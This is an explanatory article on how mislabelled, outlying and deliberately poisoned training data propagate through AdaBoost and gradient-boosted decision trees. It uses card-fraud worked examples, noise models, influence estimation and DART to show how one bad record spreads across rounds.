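# Corrupted and poisoned training data in boosting ensembles

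## How boosting works and how its training data can be corrupted

Boosting is a machine-learning method that combines many simple models into one accurate model. It trains the simple models one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The most common modern form, gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDT), is a standard choice for tabular data, which is data arranged in rows and columns, such as the records that banks, hospitals and shops keep. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) states that such models generally outperform deep learning on tabular data. Because each model depends on the errors of the earlier ones, a wrong entry in the training data can affect many models.

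The running example is card fraud. A bank has a table of past transactions, where each row is one example. The columns that describe the transaction (amount, country, hours since the last purchase) are its features, and another column holds its label (+1 for fraud, −1 for legitimate). Training means finding a rule that predicts the labels of these examples from their features, in the hope that it will also work on future transactions. When the bank wants to predict a number instead, such as the size of a loss, that number is usually called a target rather than a label.

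### Weak learners, rounds and the weighted vote

The simple model in each step is a weak learner, which needs to be only slightly better than guessing. Being right 51% of the time on a two-way question is enough, according to *CSC 311*, a University of Toronto lecture course (Grosse, Maddison and colleagues, 2020). The weak learner is usually a small decision tree, which sorts examples using yes-or-no questions about their features. The smallest tree is a decision stump, which has one question, such as "is the amount above €500?", and one prediction for each answer.

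*A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) explains boosting through a gambler who consults an expert on horse races. The expert cannot state a complete theory of picking winners, but when shown a set of races he can always offer a rule of thumb, such as betting on the horse that has won the most races recently. The gambler must decide which races to show the expert next and how to combine the rules into one prediction. In boosting, the gambler shows the expert the races that the rules so far get wrong, and combines the rules by a vote in which better rules count for more. Each pass through this loop, called a round, adds one rule (a weak learner) to the collection (the ensemble).

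Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant first asked whether an algorithm that does barely better than chance could be "boosted" into an arbitrarily accurate one, and Schapire proved in 1989 that it could. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, removed many of the practical difficulties of the first boosting algorithms.

### AdaBoost

AdaBoost keeps a weight for each of $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ stands for the features and $y_i$ for the label. The procedure runs as follows.

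1. Give every example the same weight, $D_1(i) = 1/n$.
2. In round $t$, train a weak learner $h_t$ on the weighted examples. Its answers are +1 or −1.
3. Compute its error $\varepsilon_t$: the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
4. Set its vote weight, $\alpha_t = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$.
5. Update the example weights, $D_{t+1}(i) = D_t(i)\,e^{-\alpha_t y_i h_t(x_i)} / Z_t$, where $Z_t$ rescales them to sum to 1. Weights rise on the examples that $h_t$ got wrong and fall on the rest.
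6. After $T$ rounds, add up the votes into a score, $f(x) = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)$, and predict its sign.

Grosse and colleagues run three rounds of boosting on ten points. The first stump gets three points wrong, so its error is 0.3 and its vote weight is about 0.42. After the update, each of those three points has a weight of 1/6 and each of the other seven has 1/14, so the three mistakes make up half of the total weight. The update always makes the weak learner just trained no better than chance on the new weights, so the next one has to differ from it. The second stump has a weighted error of 0.21 and a vote weight of 0.66, and the third has an error of 0.14 and a vote weight of 0.91. The weights imply that no two stumps get the same point wrong. Any two stumps outvote the third, so the ensemble gets all ten points right even though each stump gets three wrong.

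When a weak learner cannot handle weights, Freund and Schapire suggest training it on a random sample in which heavier examples are more likely to appear.

*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) starts by defining the weights in closed form. At the start of round $t$, the weight of example $i$ is proportional to $e^{-y_i f_{t-1}(x_i)}$, where $f_{t-1}$ is the score after the previous round. The label times the score, $y_i f_{t-1}(x_i)$, is called the margin, and an example's weight depends only on its current margin. A positive margin means the prediction matches the label, and a larger one means the prediction is more confident. Many authors divide the margin by the sum of the vote weights to keep it between −1 and 1, which doesn't change its sign. If an example's label is wrong, the margin AdaBoost uses has the wrong sign too.

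A theorem guarantees that AdaBoost fits its training data as long as the weak learners keep beating chance on the reweighted data. If each weak learner beats chance by at least $\gamma$, so that its weighted error is at most $\frac{1}{2} - \gamma$, then after $T$ rounds the ensemble gets at most a fraction $e^{-2\gamma^2 T}$ of the training examples wrong. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the training error can therefore come arbitrarily close to zero. If every weak learner has a weighted error of 40%, for example, the bound drops below one in a thousand after 350 rounds, so an ensemble trained on 1,000 examples must match every label, including the wrong ones. With many wrong labels and very simple trees, however, the weak learners may stop beating chance.

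Fitting the training set perfectly often does no harm. Freund and Schapire report runs in which the error on new data kept falling long after the training error had reached zero. They also warn that boosting seems especially susceptible to noise, because the examples it weights most heavily often turn out to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

### Gradient-boosted decision trees

*Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) set out the general form of gradient boosting, which replaces the example weights with something more flexible, the gradient of a loss function. The loss function $L(y, F)$ measures how bad a score $F$ is when the truth is $y$. Squared error is a common choice for numeric targets. For each example, the gradient gives the direction and strength of the change in score that would reduce the loss fastest, and each new tree approximates those changes. The steps below follow *Stochastic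 gradient boosting* (Friedman, 2002).

1. Start from the best constant score, $F_0 = \arg\min_c \sum_i L(y_i, c)$. For squared error this is the average target.
2. In round $t$, compute for every example the negative gradient $r_i = -\partial L(y_i, F)/\partial F$ at the current score $F = F_{t-1}(x_i)$. For squared error this is, up to a constant factor, the target minus the prediction.
3. Fit a small tree to the $r_i$ by least squares. The tree sorts the examples into groups $R_1, \dots, R_J$, its leaves.
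4. Give each leaf the value that most reduces the loss of the examples in it, $c_j = \arg\min_c \sum_{x_i \in R_j} L(y_i, F_{t-1}(x_i) + c)$.
5. Add a fraction of that value to the score of everything in the leaf: $F_t(x) = F_{t-1}(x) + \nu\, c_j$ for $x$ in $R_j$, with a learning rate $\nu$ between 0 and 1.
6. Stop after $T$ rounds. For classification, convert the final score into a probability.

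Current libraries shorten steps 4 and 5. In the notation of Brophy and colleagues, each leaf adds $-\eta \sum g_i / (\sum h_i + \lambda)$, where $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss for the examples in the leaf, $\eta$ is the learning rate (the $\nu$ above), and $\lambda$ is a constant that reduces the amount small leaves add.

Suppose that 10% of the bank's training transactions are frauds. The starting score corresponds to a fraud probability of 0.1 for everyone. Under the usual logistic loss, the negative gradient is 0.9 for each fraud and −0.1 for each legitimate payment, and the second derivative is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both. The first tree puts 20 transactions, 12 of them frauds, into one leaf. The negative gradients add up to 12 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 10 and the second derivatives to 1.8. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the defaults in the documentation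 of XGBoost, a widely used GBDT library, the leaf adds 0.3 × 10/2.8 ≈ 1.07 to the score, and the predicted probability for all 20 rises from 10% to about 24%. Later rounds move it closer to 60%, the share of frauds in the leaf. All 20 transactions get the same adjustment, including the eight legitimate ones, so each label in a leaf affects the scores of the other transactions there.

Multiplying by a learning rate below 1 is called shrinkage. It improves accuracy but requires more rounds. In the preprint of the gradient boosting paper, *Greedy Function Approximation*, Friedman (1999) trained a squared-error booster on 5,000 simulated examples. With a learning rate of 1, it did best after 15 rounds, with an error of 0.48 relative to the best constant prediction. With a learning rate of 0.125, it needed 146 rounds and reached an error of 0.32.

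AdaBoost fits the same scheme, with $e^{-yF}$ as its loss. Boosters differ in how they respond to bad data largely because their losses grow at different rates when an example's label and score disagree.

### Training, validation and test sets

Practitioners split their data into three parts. They fit the trees to the training set and use the validation set to choose settings, most importantly the number of rounds. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate the error on new data.

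The names "validation" and "test" are not used consistently. Friedman trained on 5,000 examples, used a "test sample" of 2,500 to choose the number of rounds and measured the final error on a "validation sample" of 5,000, the reverse of today's usage. LightGBM, another major GBDT library, accepts "test" as an alternative name for the validation data, according to its settings page, *Parameters*. Anyone judging a finished model therefore needs to know how each set was used, because a score on data that helped to choose the number of rounds tends to make the model look better than it is.

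Unlike Friedman, a bank cannot generate a final sample without noise, and its three sets normally come from one source with the same faults. If 5% of the test labels are random errors, a perfect model will score 95%, and a model that is actually right 90% of the time will score 86%. Random errors are tolerable because the better model still scores higher on average. One-sided errors are worse. If customers rarely report small frauds, the test set labels those frauds as legitimate, and a model that catches them is marked wrong.

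### Kinds of corruption

Learning theorists distinguish benign noise, which affects all examples in the same way, from adversarial noise, where someone corrupts different examples in different ways to mislead the learner. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines one benign and two adversarial models. Several other kinds of noise occur in practice.

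| Corruption | What happens to the data | Example in fraud detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Each label reverses independently with the same probability, below one half | A software fault swaps "fraud" and "legitimate" on a random 2% of rows |
| Class-dependent errors | Labels of one class are wrong more often than labels of the other | Cardholders overlook one fraud in five, and those frauds stay in the table as legitimate |
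| Outlying targets | A numeric target lies far from its proper value | A lost decimal point turns a loss of €49.99 into €4,999 |
| Outlying features | A feature takes an extreme or impossible value | A typing error makes a customer 430 years old |
| Malicious noise | An adversary may replace a random share of the examples with anything | An intruder can rewrite whichever 3% of records happen to pass through one hacked server |
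| Nasty noise | An adversary sees all the data, then chooses which share to replace | An insider searches the whole table and overwrites the 3% of records that best expose a fraud ring |
| Targeted label flips | An attacker reverses the labels of selected examples to change particular predictions | The insider marks past frauds at one online shop as legitimate, so that new ones there will pass |
| Backdoor | An attacker plants a pattern that triggers an error, while ordinary accuracy stays intact | The attacker inserts frauds of exactly €13.37 with the label "legitimate", then steals in that amount |

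The last four are poisoning, meaning that somebody alters the data on purpose to change the model. The others are usually accidents, though an attacker can imitate them.

Random label flips are, in theory, the mildest kind of corruption. Blanc and colleagues recount that many efficient learning algorithms can be modified to reach arbitrarily high accuracy at any flip rate bounded away from one half. The errors are not systematic, so they average out with enough data. This result does not apply to off-the-shelf boosters, which lack the modifications.

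Under squared error, outliers in the target do much more harm to boosted trees than outliers in the features. A tree uses only the order of a feature's values, so an age of 430 has the same effect on a split as an age of 100 would if either were the highest in the table. Friedman compared three losses on 100 simulated problems, first with well-behaved noise and then with noise that produces many extreme values. Under the extreme noise, the squared-error booster's error was on average 364.6% above that of the best method on each problem. A booster using the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, averaged 1.0% above the best. With well-behaved noise, the Huber version averaged 0.9% above the best and squared error 0.2%. The simulations had about as much noise as signal, but the gap under extreme noise is wide enough that squared error looks like a poor default for targets nobody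 has checked.

The two adversarial models differ in how the corrupted examples are chosen. Under malicious noise at rate $\eta$, each example is independently selected with probability $\eta$, and the adversary may replace both the features and the label of any selected example. The remaining examples are still a random sample from the true distribution, so the adversary can add misleading records but cannot choose which genuine ones to remove. Under nasty noise, the adversary reads the entire dataset before choosing which examples to replace, so it can remove the few records that matter most. The number it may replace is random and averages a share $\eta$ of the total. Under mild conditions, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee with a deterministic prediction rule is $\eta/(1-\eta)$ with malicious noise and $2\eta$ with nasty noise. At a noise rate of 3%, these bounds are about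 3.1% and 6%.

Blanc and colleagues asked whether practical algorithms face a still harder problem when the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. They proved that they essentially do not if the learner must handle any distribution of examples. An efficient learner that tolerates malicious noise can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate, though it loses some accuracy. When the distribution is fixed and known, the tolerable rates can differ by any factor, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, used in much of cryptography). The proof uses artificial problems with a secret key hidden in the labels, so it is weak evidence about transaction tables. It does show that no general rule converts a safe level of one kind of noise into a safe level of the other.

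Targeted flips and backdoors are defined by the attacker's goal rather than by what the attacker can change. An attacker who flips chosen labels is a nasty adversary who does not change the features. A backdoor is the hardest entry in the table to notice, because the model will score normally on a test set that doesn't contain the pattern.

### Three meanings of "early"

It is natural to say that bad data does its damage "early" in boosting, and the word can mean three different things.

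On a fixed dataset, both procedures above use every example in every round. By default, XGBoost also trains each tree on all rows unless the user lowers the sampling ratio, and LightGBM leaves row sampling off. A mislabelled transaction is then present in every round, regardless of its position in the file. Its effect can still be early, because it can distort the first trees, and the later trees build on the result.

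Subsampling can keep a bad example out of the opening rounds. In the stochastic version of gradient boosting, Friedman draws a fresh random part of the data in each round, without replacement, and uses only that part to fit the tree and its leaf values. This speeds up training and can also improve accuracy. With 500 training examples, sampling about 40% of them per round typically cut the error by 11%, and by roughly half as much when the noise had many extreme values. If each round uses half of the data, a bad example has a one in eight chance of missing the first three rounds and about a one in a thousand chance of missing the first ten. LightGBM can also keep one sample for several rounds. If it redraws half of the rows every ten rounds, about half of the bad examples will be absent from the first ten trees.

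A mislabelled example can have a large influence even if it first enters training in a late round. A fraudulent transaction labelled "legitimate" has a gradient of size only 0.1 when the ensemble starts with a fraud probability of 0.1. If the transaction first enters after training on other examples has raised the predicted fraud probability for such transactions to 0.9, its gradient has a size of 0.9. Some sampling schemes also favour examples with large gradients. XGBoost has an option that makes rows with larger gradients more likely to be selected, and a similar option in LightGBM keeps the 20% of rows with the largest gradients by default. Under either option, a mislabelled example becomes more likely to be used as the rest of the model improves.

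In the third sense, the first data arrives before the rest. A warm start adds new rounds to an existing model, often with newer data; Friedman pointed out that the sequential procedure can restart where it finished. In streaming training, the model takes in batches as they arrive. In federated training, several institutions build one model without pooling their records, and some designs let them contribute in turn. In all these cases, the first trees may come entirely from the first batch or the first participant, and unless someone revises those trees, later data can only add corrections. Suppose a fraudster plants records in a bank's data in January. If the bank retrains from scratch each month on its full history, every round uses those records alongside everything collected since. If it instead trains in January and adds trees each month, the planted records help shape the first trees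 before any February data exists.

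## Tracing a corrupted example through the rounds

### AdaBoost with one wrong label

A training set has ten card transactions, each with a weight of 0.1. Nine have the right label. The tenth is a fraud that the bank's table lists as legitimate. If the first weak learner finds the true rule, its predictions differ from the table's labels only on the tenth transaction. Its weighted error is then 0.1, and its vote weight is ½ ln 9, or about 1.10.

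*On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost* (Belanich and Ortiz, 2012) gives the weight update in a form that is easy to work out by hand. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of every example the weak learner missed by $1/(2\varepsilon)$ and every other weight by $1/(2(1-\varepsilon))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the weak learner's error. The missed examples always end up with half of the total weight. Here the weak learner missed only the mislabelled example, so that example's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and each of the other nine falls to about 0.056. If the next weak learner trains on a random sample drawn with these weights, instead of using the weights directly, about half the rows in the sample will be copies of the mislabelled example.

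In round 2, any rule that misses the mislabelled tenth transaction has an error of at least 0.5. Suppose the best rule fits the wrong label but misses three transactions with correct labels. Its error is 3 × 0.056 = 0.167 and its vote weight is 0.80. Those three transactions now share half of the total weight. The tenth still has 0.3 of the total, even though the round 2 rule matched its label, because its weight depends on all the votes so far. Those votes give it a margin of 0.80 − 1.10 = −0.29, so the ensemble still correctly classifies it as fraud.

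In round 3, using the true rule again would give an error of 0.3. A rule that matches the four heavy transactions and misses the other six has an error of only 0.2, because each of those six now weighs 0.033. AdaBoost therefore ranks a rule that is right about three of the ten transactions above one that is right about all ten. The table shows how the weights change into a fourth round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
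|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the mislabelled transaction | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.188 |
| Total weight of the three | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.313 |
| Total weight of the six | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| What the weak learner misses | the mislabelled one | the three | the six | the mislabelled one |
| Vote weight | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Transactions it is really right about | 10 | 6 | 3 | 10 |

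After three rounds, the vote works as it did for the three stumps in the earlier ten-point example, and the ensemble matches all ten labels, including the wrong one. It therefore classifies nine transactions correctly, one fewer than its first weak learner did alone.

The first jump in weight depends on the first weak learner's accuracy. If 10 labels out of 1,000 are wrong and the first weak learner misses only those examples, the weight of each one rises fiftyfold. A weak learner with an error of 40% raises the weight of each example it misses by only a quarter. Wrong labels therefore stand out most on easy problems, where a weak learner gets almost everything else right.

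Most of the damage in the example also comes through correctly labeled data. The second and third weak learners are poor because, to fit one wrong label, they misclassify three and six correctly labeled transactions, respectively. The arithmetic would be the same if the label were right, though. If the tenth transaction had been a legitimate purchase that merely looked like fraud, the final ensemble would have improved on the first rule.

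### When the rounds continue

Suppose AdaBoost can choose only among these three rules and always takes the one with the lowest error. Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire, in *On the Dynamics of Boosting*, analysed the same pattern with three examples and three weak learners, each of which misses one example, and showed that the weights quickly settle into a repeating cycle of three rounds. The groups in the table behave like their single examples, since each rule misses all of a group or none of it. The mislabelled transaction's weight therefore cycles through 0.5, 0.309 and 0.191. It averages one third of the total, more than three times its equal share, for as long as training continues.

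In the long run each rule gets a third of the vote, so the rule that is right about all ten transactions has the same weight as the one that is right about three. Every label, including the wrong one, ends with a margin of 1/3 (after dividing by the total vote). Rudin and her co-authors found that this is the largest minimum margin any combination of the three rules can reach, so the result is ideal by the measure theorists often use to explain AdaBoost's success.

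Experiments by the statistician Leo Breiman, whom Belanich and Ortiz quote, suggested that AdaBoost tends to equalise how often the weak learners miss each case, and he rejected the common account that it concentrates on hard cases. The cycle fits his description, because the weak learners miss every transaction once in three rounds. That seems a reasonable way to share out errors when the labels are correct, but it also means that two in every three weak learners have to match a wrong label.

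On real data the weights rarely follow such a regular pattern. *The Dynamics of AdaBoost Weights Tells You What's Hard to Classify* tracked the weights of individual examples and found none that settled at a positive value, so each must either fade to zero or keep changing. At a 2012 conference, researchers formally asked whether the weights always end in a cycle, and *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) answered with a computer-assisted counterexample in which they never approach one. Belanich and Ortiz proved that the average of almost any function of the weights converges as rounds accumulate, under conditions that include an eventual end to ties for the best weak learner. The average weight of a mislabelled example can therefore converge even if the weight itself never does.

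Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, measured how much weight AdaBoost gives to mislabeled examples. He corrupted 560 of the 2,800 labels in the "sick" dataset and ran AdaBoost with full decision trees for up to 100 rounds. The corrupted examples' share of the weight quickly approached one half, although they were only a fifth of the data. At one half, the average corrupted example weighs four times as much as the average clean one. AdaBoost's update gives half of the weight to the examples the latest tree misclassified, but these can include clean examples, so the update alone does not guarantee this result.

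Many of the trees in that experiment had error rates near 0.45 on held-out data. Dietterich had corrupted the held-out labels too, so even a perfect tree would have had an error rate of about 0.20, but 0.45 is still close to guessing. He suggested that after a few rounds most of the heavily weighted examples are mislabelled, so the trees learn mainly from wrong labels. That agrees with the hand-worked example, where the weak learners' accuracy on the true labels fell from ten out of ten to six and then three.

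### Gradient boosting with one wrong target

Now suppose the bank wants to predict the loss on each transaction. Ten transactions all had a loss of €0, but a typing error changed one of the targets to €100. A squared-error booster starts from the average target, so the error makes it predict €10 for every transaction before it builds the first tree.

The residual (the target minus the prediction) is now 90 for the corrupted transaction and −10 for each of the others. Suppose every tree splits the ten transactions into the same two leaves of five. The residuals in the corrupted transaction's leaf sum to 90 − 40 = 50, so the leaf's value is the average, 10. The other leaf's value is −10. With a learning rate of 1, the predictions for the other four transactions in the corrupted transaction's leaf rise from 10 to 20, and the predictions for the five in the other leaf fall to 0, which is correct.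 The residuals in each leaf now average zero, so further trees with the same split change nothing.

The mean squared training error, measured against the recorded targets, falls from 900 to 800. But for the nine transactions with correct targets, the mean squared error rises from 100 to about 178, because the predictions for four of them are now off by 20.

Shrinkage delays this result without changing it. After $t$ rounds with a learning rate $\nu$, the prediction in the corrupted leaf is $20 - 10(1-\nu)^t$. With $\nu = 0.1$, the prediction is 11 after one round, 16.5 after ten and 19.9 after fifty. A low learning rate makes the companions safer only if training stops early enough.

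They can recover if a later tree separates the corrupted transaction from them. Suppose a tree with three leaves puts it in one, its four companions in another and the remaining five in the third. The residuals are 80, −20 and 0. With a learning rate of 1, the prediction for the corrupted transaction rises to its recorded target of 100 and the predictions for the companions return to 0. With a rate of 0.1, the companions need 29 such rounds to come within 1 of zero. The error remains in the model, because any new transaction that lands in the isolated leaf will get a prediction of 100. A mild error that affected several transactions has become a severe one in a small region.

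Trees tend to isolate the corrupted transaction when nothing prevents it, because a regression tree chooses the split that reduces the squared error most. At the start, a split that leaves the corrupted transaction in a leaf of $m$ transactions reduces the total squared error by $1000(10-m)/m$. The reduction is 9,000 if it is alone and 1,000 if it is in a leaf of five. If the features allow it, the first tree will isolate the transaction, and with a learning rate of 1 the predictions for the other nine will go from 10 to 0. A minimum leaf size, which many people set to avoid overfitting, can keep the predictions for the other four transactions in the corrupted transaction's leaf at 20, as can features that are identical for all five. The right minimum depends on which kind of damage matters more to the bank.

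Under logistic loss, flipping a yes-or-no label changes that example's gradient by exactly 1, whatever the current score, so one mistake has a bounded effect, whereas a mistyped numeric target can be wrong by any amount. If one fraud is relabeled as legitimate in the earlier leaf of 20 transactions, 12 of them frauds, the negative gradients add up to 9 instead of 10, and the predicted fraud probability after the first tree is about 22.6% instead of 24.5%. With more rounds, it approaches 55% instead of 60%. In a leaf of 200, one flip would change the final probability by only half a percentage point.

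The two methods also differ after a model has fitted the bad example. AdaBoost rescales the weights in every round, so it can repeatedly increase the weight of an example that the ensemble has already fitted, as in the cycle of three rounds. Residuals under squared error are not rescaled, so they can all shrink to zero, leaving later trees with nothing to correct.

### The cascade effect

In the three-leaf repair, the corrupted transaction affected only the four that shared its first leaf, because the tree had a separate leaf for each group. With only two leaves per tree, isolating the corrupted transaction puts the other nine together. The four companions have residuals of −20 and the other five have residuals of 0, so the value of their shared leaf is −8.9. The companions' predictions fall from 20 to 11.1. The other five never shared a leaf with the corrupted transaction, but their predictions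 fall from the correct value of 0 to −8.9. If the next tree uses the original split, the five return to 0 and the companions reach 2.2.

One example changes the value of its leaf, and therefore the predictions for every example in that leaf. Those examples have different gradients in the next round, when they may be in different leaves with different neighbours. The neighbours' predictions then change too, and the changes continue to spread in later rounds. Brophy and colleagues call this the cascade effect.

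A method called LeafInfluence, from Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, puts numbers on the chain. It asks how much each leaf value would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $w_i$ be the weight of example $i$ in training and $\theta$ the value of a leaf in round $t$. With no shrinkage and no regularisation constant, and with all other weights equal to 1, the answer is

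$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial w_i} = -\frac{\mathbb{1}[i \in \text{leaf}]\,(g_i + h_i\theta) + \sum_{j \in \text{leaf}} (h_j + k_j\theta)\,J_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in \text{leaf}} h_j}.$$

The letters $g$, $h$ and $k$ stand for the first, second and third derivatives of the loss at the current predictions.

The first term in the numerator is the direct effect. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[i \in \text{leaf}]$ is 1 if example $i$ is in this leaf and 0 otherwise, so an example can directly affect only its own leaf. The quantity $g_i + h_i\theta$ is approximately the gradient that remains after adding the leaf value. The direct effect is therefore large for an example that the leaf still fits very poorly and almost zero for one that it fits well.

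The second term is the cascade. $J_{ij}$ is the change that example $i$ has already caused in the prediction for example $j$ through all the earlier trees. The factor $h_j$ converts that change into a change in $j$'s gradient. The factor $k_j\theta$ accounts for the change in $j$'s second derivative, which affects the denominator of the leaf value. Under squared error, $k_j$ is zero, so this part disappears. The sum runs over every example in the leaf, so example $i$ can affect a leaf it isn't in if it has already changed the predictions for some of the examples there.

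The denominator is the sum of the second derivatives in the leaf. Under squared error, this sum equals the number of examples, so each example has less influence in a larger leaf.

The accumulated changes start at zero, which treats the starting prediction as fixed. Each tree then adds to $J_{ij}$ the change in the value of the leaf that contains $j$. Sharchilev and co-authors describe a snowball effect, in which the leaves with the largest accumulated changes tend to change most in the next round.

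The ten targets show why both terms are necessary. Here the squared error is scaled so that $g$ is the prediction minus the target and $h$ is 1. In the first tree with the five-and-five split, the corrupted transaction has $g = 10 - 100 = -90$ and its leaf has $\theta = 10$. No earlier tree exists, so the cascade term is zero. The derivative is −(−90 + 10)/5 = 16, so adding a little weight to the corrupted transaction raises the leaf value at a rate of 16 per unit of weight. For each of the other four transactions in the leaf, the same calculation gives −(10 + 10)/5 = −4, an effect a quarter as large and in the opposite direction.

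In the second tree, the leaf value is 0 and the corrupted transaction's gradient is −80, so the direct term is again 16. All five transactions in the leaf now have an accumulated change of 16, so the cascade term is −16. The two terms cancel, as they should, because the first tree has already brought the leaf to its average and the second adds nothing, whatever the weights. Without the cascade term, the accumulated change would grow by 16 in every round and reach 160 after ten trees, even though the prediction stays at 20.

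The formula gives a slope, so it is less reliable for a large change such as removing an example. Removing the corrupted transaction reduces its weight by 1. With a slope of 16, the formula estimates that the predictions for the other transactions in the leaf would fall from 20 to 4, whereas refitting the leaf without the corrupted transaction would give 0.

Sharchilev and colleagues also tested how much the cascade matters on a real dataset, using the CatBoost library. They ranked training examples by their influence on individual predictions and compared these rankings with those from retraining the model without each example. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement. For examples whose removal left the splits unchanged, refitting the leaves with the full cascade scored 1.00, while ignoring the cascade scored 0.38. Following the cascade through just the eight most affected leaves of each tree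 scored 0.87, which suggests that most of its effect passes through a few leaves.

The running time of the full calculation for one training example grows with the number of trees times the square of the number of examples, because a change in any prediction can affect any later leaf. In experiments by Brophy and colleagues, LeafInfluence was slower than retraining the model without the example. Their shortcut ignores these knock-on effects and still does well at finding influential groups of examples, so the effects may matter less for detecting bad data than for predicting exactly what one bad record will do.

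### When the tree itself changes

LeafInfluence keeps every split fixed and adjusts only the leaf values. This is exact for a small enough change in an example's weight, unless two splits are tied. Adding, removing or relabelling a whole example is a larger change, which shifts leaf values smoothly but may abruptly switch a split to another feature or threshold.

Flipping a single label can change which weak learner is chosen first. Suppose a stump on the amount misclassifies 20 of 1,000 transactions and a stump on the country misclassifies 21. Flipping the label of a transaction that only the first stump classified correctly changes the counts to 21 and 20, so the first weak learner splits on country instead of amount. Every later round then starts from different errors. The effect on accuracy could still be small, because the two stumps were almost equally good and a later round can add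 the stump on the amount.

In tests by Sharchilev and colleagues, the fixed-split method failed when removing an example changed a split. Its score for agreement with real retraining fell to 0.10, and following the cascade through more leaves did not help. LeafInfluence scored 1.00 even for these examples, but that score measured agreement with the true slope for a tiny change in weight, which leaves the splits unchanged. It does not show that the formula can predict the result of deleting such an example.

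Brophy and colleagues found direct evidence that a single training example can change the structure of the trees. They counted how often each training example shared a leaf with a chosen test example. When they retrained the model without the training example whose absence changed that test prediction the most, the counts changed noticeably. They had picked the most influential example, so a typical wrong label should disturb the splits less.

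The combined effect of several bad examples is also not simply the sum of their separate effects. The same researchers retrained without each example in turn and ranked the examples by the result. Removing the top two together changed the test loss less, on average, than removing the first alone, so one removal could counteract another. If a bank has 50 suspicious records, measuring the damage from each one separately and adding the results could therefore give a badly wrong total, even if all 50 measurements were exact.

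### Why the first trees matter so much

The cascade explains how an early error can reach later trees. How much the first trees themselves contribute to the final prediction is a separate question. Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach (2015), in *DART*, measured this for gradient boosting on a regression task with CT scan slices, using the absolute value of each tree's average output over the training data. Without shrinkage, this value was about 15 orders of magnitude smaller for the 100th tree than for the first. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap was about 4 orders of magnitude.

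They conclude that the model becomes very sensitive to the decisions of its first tree, while later trees affect only a few examples. Shrinkage helps because it prevents the first tree from setting the overall level of the predictions by itself, so later trees contribute to that level too.

The numbers are less alarming than they sound because the booster in this experiment started from a prediction of zero, so its first tree had to learn the average target as well as the differences between examples. Under squared error without shrinkage, the residuals after that tree average exactly zero, and so does the output of every later tree. A gap of 15 orders of magnitude is about what rounding error would produce. With a learning rate of 0.1, each tree removes a tenth of the remaining average, so the 100th tree's average should be $0.9^{99}$, or about 0.00003, of the first tree's. This gap of between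 4 and 5 orders of magnitude is in line with the measurement.

A tree can also make large corrections while its average output is zero. The three-leaf tree above added 80 to one prediction, subtracted 20 from four and left five unchanged. These outputs average zero, yet they fully corrected the companions' predictions. Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach also checked a measure in which positive and negative outputs cannot cancel, and the first tree was still larger by orders of magnitude. This is better evidence that the first tree dominates, although this measure also includes the overall level of the targets. In a booster that starts from the average target, the starting constant captures that level instead of the first tree. Corrupted targets can distort the constant just as easily, as happened with the starting prediction of 10.

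DART, the method the paper is named after, spreads the work more evenly by temporarily dropping trees during training. Each round goes as follows.

1. Drop each existing tree with a small probability. If none drops out, pick one at random.
2. Compute the gradients from the predictions of the remaining trees.
3. Fit a new tree to those gradients.
4. If $k$ trees were missing, multiply the new tree by $1/(k+1)$ and each of the missing trees by $k/(k+1)$, then put them all back.

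The new tree has to correct some of the errors that the dropped trees had corrected, so it cannot specialise in the few they left. Since the old and new trees now correct the same errors, the rescaling keeps their total from overshooting. The method is ordinary gradient boosting if no trees are ever dropped, and a random forest, in which the trees do not depend on each other, if all of them are dropped in every round. In the CT experiment, the average contribution of DART's trees barely declined over the rounds.

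Spreading contributions evenly across trees does not remove corruption if every tree trains on the corrupted example. If boosting starts from zero on the same ten targets and uses the five-and-five split each time, the first tree predicts 20 for the corrupted leaf. When DART drops that tree, the second trains on the same targets and also predicts 20. Rescaling halves both predictions, so they still add up to 20, and the four companions have the same error as before, now split between two trees.

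Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach tested DART for accuracy but not for resistance to poisoning. On the CT data with 1,000 trees, its error was 27.98, compared with 29.28 for ordinary gradient boosting with shrinkage, after tuning both. On a web page ranking task, it scored 46.70 compared with 46.31, where higher is better. These gains on ordinary data are useful, but they give no direct evidence that DART resists wrong labels or planted records, and the ten-target example is a reason not to assume it does.

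## What random label errors can do to a booster

Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that many boosters cannot rely on random label flips averaging out, even with enough data. Random flips should otherwise be the easiest corruption to survive.

The usual explanation for AdaBoost's trouble with noisy data had been its exponential weights. Other boosters use losses that grow more slowly, partly to fix this. LogitBoost uses the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-z})$ at margin $z$. MadaBoost uses $1-z$ for negative margins and $e^{-z}$ for positive ones. As *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) points out, an example with a strongly negative margin $m$ adds $e^{-m}$ to AdaBoost's loss but only about $-m$ to LogitBoost's. At a margin of −10, the two losses are about 22,000 and 10. A slower-growing loss helps, but the theorem shows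 that it does not solve the problem.

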